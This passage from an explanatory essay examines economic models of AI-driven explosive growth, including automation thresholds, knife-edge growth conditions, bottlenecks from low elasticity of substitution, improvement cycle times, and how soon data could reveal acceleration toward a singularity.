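These are the same three exponents as in the first numerical example, where the economy began at 2% growth and the singularity was 500 years away. Software improves so much faster than that economy grew that a similar departure from the exact value matters within a decade. Existing estimates of βS are too rough for us to distinguish the three cases.

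The uncertainty about βS matters much less once AI also does research in other fields. With βS at 1.1 and software research fully automated, AI would need to do only about 2% of hardware research to push the sum above 1. If automation is equal across all fields, increasing βS from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the threshold only from 13.1% to 13.4%.

The condition treats each f as constant, but growth can also be very fast while automation is spreading. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can cheaply do 90% of tasks and people move to the remaining 10%. If tasks substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and AI does its own tasks in practically unlimited quantity, output rises 100-fold. That equals about 17.5 years of growth at 30% a year, but the gain happens only once and could take much longer. Unlimited AI labour is a generous assumption, since they estimate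 that all the computing hardware that existed when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Predicting when the shares will rise requires a model of AI development. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of AI development based on computing power with a model of automation and a semi-endogenous growth model, in which investment responds to the economy and rapid adjustment is costly. Users can change the parameters and policies in an interactive version. Trammell and Korinek report that the model predicts near-complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid growth, but warn that parts of such models are speculative.

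### What current measures of research automation capture

AI already does a measurable part of software research at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for running finished models.

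Using 0.46 as fS in the condition would be a mistake, because it is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over and excludes the work they kept. It also covers tasks of only one length, and longer tasks need more help. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI also measures its agents' work in workdays, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

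It is also hard to infer fS from the speed of AI progress. In a November 2026 assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In the growth model, the effect of AI on research effort depends on both fS and the amount of AI labour. Research effort would double with either a tenfold increase in AI labour if fS is 0.3 or a thousandfold increase if fS is 0.1.

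Spending may be a better guide to f. The condition treats f as an exponent, which equals AI's share of the combined cost of researchers and AI if a company divides its budget efficiently between them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Assuming that researcher costs the company $4,000 a day, AI's share would be about 0.38. To meet the condition, AI would still have to do about 12% of hardware research or make up the difference elsewhere. But OpenAI's computing costs differ from list prices, and a company that is still learning to use its agents may be spending too much or too little on them.

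Surveys of staff do not fill the gap. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. The explosion condition is one reason to take that possibility seriously, since the shares it requires outside software can be far below 100%. None of these measures covers hardware research, where automation matters most in the calibration.

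## Whether explosive growth is as fragile as steady growth

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that forecasts of explosive growth have the same defect as models of steady growth. Hammond calls the explosions forecast by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". In the AK model, growth is steady only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1, and a slightly higher exponent sends output to infinity. If this sensitivity fully explained the forecasts, they would result from the choice of model and not from anything we know about AI.

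### A range of values instead of one

Unlike steady growth, a finite-time singularity requires only that φ be above 1. A range of values meets this condition, so it is not a knife-edge condition by Growiec's definition.

Growth can exceed 30% a year, Davidson's criterion, even if φ is not above 1. If φ is 0.9 and growth starts at 40%, it slows immediately but stays above 30% for about eight years, while output rises nearly 18-fold.

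Hammond's own summary of Erdil and Besiroglu contains such a range. If the ratio λ/β is 0.32, growth accelerates for any exponent on capital above 0.68. Hammond's better objection is that the ratio would fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. The exponent needed for growth to accelerate would then rise towards 1, and the range would shrink towards the single value that the AK model assumes. But Hammond's evidence that the ratio would fall is weak. One example is the poor working conditions of guest workers in Qatar, which concern extra workers in production and have little bearing on research.

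### How far away the ceiling is

The range exists only if dX/dt = αX^φ holds at every size of X. Growiec's theorem on plateaus and explosions doesn't cover models that already explode, but a similar change to the equation can stop the explosion. Subtracting a term that grows faster than X^φ, however small its coefficient, makes X level off. Adding such a term doesn't prevent the explosion, whereas either change ends steady growth.

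The table shows four economies that start with a stock of 1 and growth of about 2%.

| Equation for dX/dt | Highest growth rate | Growth above 30% | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02X^1.1 | no limit | from year 467 | infinite in year 500 |
| 0.02X^1.1 − 0.00000001X² | 7%, around year 370 | never | levels off at about 10 million |
| 0.02X² | no limit | from year 47 | infinite in year 50 |
| 0.02X² − 0.0001X³ | 100%, around year 51 | years 48 to 52 | levels off at 200 |

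In the second row, the subtracted term initially lowers growth by only one part in two million, yet growth never gets near 30%. In the last row, the ceiling is only 200 times the starting stock, yet growth passes 30% and peaks at 100%. The difference comes from the exponent φ. A tenfold larger stock raises the growth rate tenfold when φ is 2, but only by about a quarter when φ is 1.1. With φ at 1.1, a ceiling of this kind would have to be about 20 trillion times the starting stock for growth to reach 30%. How far φ exceeds 1 and how distant the ceiling is therefore matter more than whether φ is above or below 1.

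The same is true of the 13% automation threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8% of tasks already doubles the steady growth rate in their model, and that output may take many decades to diverge when automation is just above the threshold.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how long a software singularity might take, as an illustration rather than a forecast. They take a 90% range for λ/β of about 0.73 to 2.09 from earlier work and assume that software initially doubles about every four and a half months. Under these assumptions, there is a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. The average wait is infinite, because ratios barely above 1 imply enormous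 delays.

### Acceleration without a singularity

Growth can also accelerate for ever without becoming infinite at any date. Growiec gave an example in 2010:

dX/dt = gX ln X

The growth rate of X is g ln X, so it rises as X does. The logarithm of X grows exponentially, which makes X the exponential of an exponential. Economists call this double exponential growth, and under it X stays finite at every date. Robert Solow overlooked this possibility in 1994, when he wrote that a rising growth rate would make the capital stock infinite in finite time.

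With g at 0.02 and a starting stock of about 2.7, the growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every 35 years. It reaches 30% after 135 years, more than three centuries earlier than in the economy with φ at 1.1, although only the latter has a singularity.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the same equation to AI systems that help to build better ones. For any equation dA/dt = f(A), the time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

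total time = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total is finite, A has a singularity. The total is finite for A^1.1 and infinite for A log A, so there is a narrow zone in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord suggests that AI research could fall in this zone if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, but concedes that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push it out of the zone.

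The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time that each improvement takes. In a differential equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. But a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help with the next. A finite number of these cycles, each with a finite gain, can't make A infinite. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles, which must shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite, while their gains add up without limit.

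Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. If AI researchers took two years to double computing speed and then worked twice as fast, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, leading to a singularity after four years. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so A has no singularity even if every cycle multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, a singularity occurs even if that cycle adds only 1/n to A.

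That boundary is as sharp as the one at φ = 1, but we have little reason to expect AI research to be near it. Any minimum cycle time, whether an hour or a year, rules out a singularity, and Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, and improving how models are trained takes months. Redesigning the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but those gains would soon run out.

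Growth can still be very fast with a minimum cycle time, however. Li and colleagues prove that there is no singularity if all the feedback from improvements to the AI workforce passes through a fixed delay. But with a delay of three months and λ/β at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had improved 10-fold would reach 100-fold after about six months, 10,000-fold after about a year and 100-million-fold after about a year and a half.

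Ord expects that once cycles can't get shorter, growth could settle at a fast exponential rate before levelling off. Exponential growth in this phase would require every cycle to multiply A by the same factor. This is equivalent to φ = 1 in discrete steps, so Growiec's theorem applies here too.

### Bottlenecks

A different objection is that tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. Hammond quotes their finding that such bottlenecks can keep growth balanced "even with nearly complete automation".

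Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report, considers 30% economic growth very unlikely. He points to farming, where one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Productivity like this has made food cheap, and agriculture has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of per cent. Similarly, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, yet US productivity growth has if anything slowed.

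The 13% threshold leaves this effect out, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1. That is itself a knife-edge value. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks and people do the rest, and AI labour then increases M-fold while the number of people stays the same. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

(0.13M^ρ + 0.87)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes M^0.13.

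| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times the AI labour | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 times | 1.15 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.99 | 2.4 times | about 970,000 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | unlimited |
| 1.1 | 3.3 times | unlimited |

Assuming an elasticity of 1 is harmless if the true value is close to 1, but seriously misleading if it is far below. At 0.99, output has a ceiling, unlike at 1, but the ceiling is so high that the difference hardly matters. At 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would raise output by only 15%.

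A low elasticity also weakens the feedback loop as it runs. At an elasticity of 0.9, a thousandfold increase in AI labour cuts AI's share of output from 13% to about 6.5%. The explosion condition treats this share as constant, so in an economy that started at the threshold, the share would fall to about half the level required for an explosion. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti made this argument in 2026, and Davidson and colleagues call the effect "endogenous dampening".

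Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but show that AI can offset the dampening if it takes over new tasks fast enough. In the example, AI would have to go from 13% to about 23% of tasks during the thousandfold increase to keep its share of output constant. On this account, the explosion depends on the pace of automation as well as its extent. If some tasks can never be automated, the dampening returns once AI has taken over the rest.

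AI research may have its own bottleneck, because researchers need computing power for experiments and better software does not supply more chips. If chips and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, automating software research alone would probably not be enough for an explosion. AI companies' spending doesn't settle whether chips can replace researchers. Computing has become cheaper relative to salaries, and companies have devoted more of their budgets to it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But experiments on the largest models have become more expensive, and companies would also devote more of their budgets to computing if they couldn't do without those experiments.

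In response to the review, Davidson argued that very large gains were possible before bottlenecks limited growth. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people consumed more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30%. Davidson thought this would not need much new infrastructure, which seems optimistic, since a hundred times as many large houses and private aircraft would need many mines and factories. The example does show that such growth would not depend on inventing entirely new goods. Davidson also pointed to expert services such as medicine, law and teaching, which AI could multiply with far less construction.

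### Growiec's forecast and the replication argument

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) makes a forecast that combines full automation with a bottleneck. He divides the inputs to production into hardware and software. Hardware is anything that acts physically, including machines, computers and human muscles. Software is the instructions, whether they come from human thought or AI. Both are essential, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1.

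Within each category, machines can replace people. Once machines vastly outnumber people, output is approximately

Y = K × F(1, Ac)

where K is the stock of machines and computers, A is technology, and c is a constant that measures how much software runs on each unit of K. As A improves, software becomes abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck, so F approaches a fixed limit. Output is then proportional to K, as in the AK model.

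Growiec expects full automation to speed up growth "likely by an order of magnitude", after which output would grow in line with computing power. World output grows by about 3% a year, so a tenfold increase in that rate would be close to Davidson's 30%. A singularity would need a further breakthrough, a new kind of programmable hardware that gradually replaced today's computers. If full automation proves impossible, human thought remains the bottleneck and growth either stays steady or slows down.

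Growiec's main scenario is therefore steady growth at a much higher rate. It needs an exact value, as his theorem requires, because doubling hardware and software together must exactly double output. If the exponent on K were 0.95 instead of 1, growth that began at 30% would fall to about 26% after ten years. With an exponent of 1.05, it would rise to about 35% over the same period, and the model would reach a singularity after 67 years.

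The usual argument for constant returns is replication. A company that builds an exact copy of a factory should get the same output from the copy. This argument extends to the whole economy only if people can copy everything that production uses. They can't copy land, ore deposits or sunlight, and where these are scarce, doubling the machines less than doubles output. A larger economy may also allow more specialisation, which would push the exponent above 1. Replication therefore supports an exponent near 1 while natural resources are plentiful, but not one that stays at exactly 1 for ever.

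Benjamin Jones raises the further problem that more physical output may add little value. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but having more of them doesn't get passengers to their destinations any faster, and congestion may slow everyone down. Duplicating the roads too would relieve the congestion, but the same number of people would gain little from a second set of cars and roads. Faster travel requires inventing a faster vehicle. Even with full automation, 30% growth in the value of output would probably depend on a stream of new products.

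### How soon data could show acceleration

A jump from 3% to 30% growth would be obvious in the statistics, but it would be harder to tell whether growth was still accelerating. Growiec noted that no data can rule out a tiny deviation from φ = 1, but Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an observer would need to test for deviations of a given size.

Their test is deliberately easy. Improvements in AI arrive one at a time. Under steady growth they arrive at a constant average rate, and under acceleration each one raises the rate by a fixed percentage. The observer knows the starting rate, that percentage and when any acceleration would have begun. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the number of improvements needed is approximately

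3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the rate with each improvement. An acceleration one-eighth as strong therefore takes four times as many improvements to detect.

The warning time depends on the size of each improvement. Suppose φ is 1.39 and software progress starts at the same pace as before. With improvements of 1% each, the observer could decide after 130 improvements, or about 6.6 months, with an average of ten months left before the singularity. If each improvement doubled capability, the observer would need only nine, but these would take about 17 months and leave less than two months.

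Real observers know much less. They have to estimate the starting rate, decide what counts as an improvement, and allow for weak acceleration. Li and colleagues show that no fixed number of observations is enough if the acceleration can be arbitrarily weak. An observer must first decide the smallest acceleration that would matter.

Clear acceleration would not show that a singularity was coming either. In Ord's example, monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how AI research behaves at capability levels nobody has yet observed. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their improvement cycles take. Cycle times that stopped falling would be evidence against a singularity, though growth could still accelerate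 if each cycle brought a larger percentage gain than the last.
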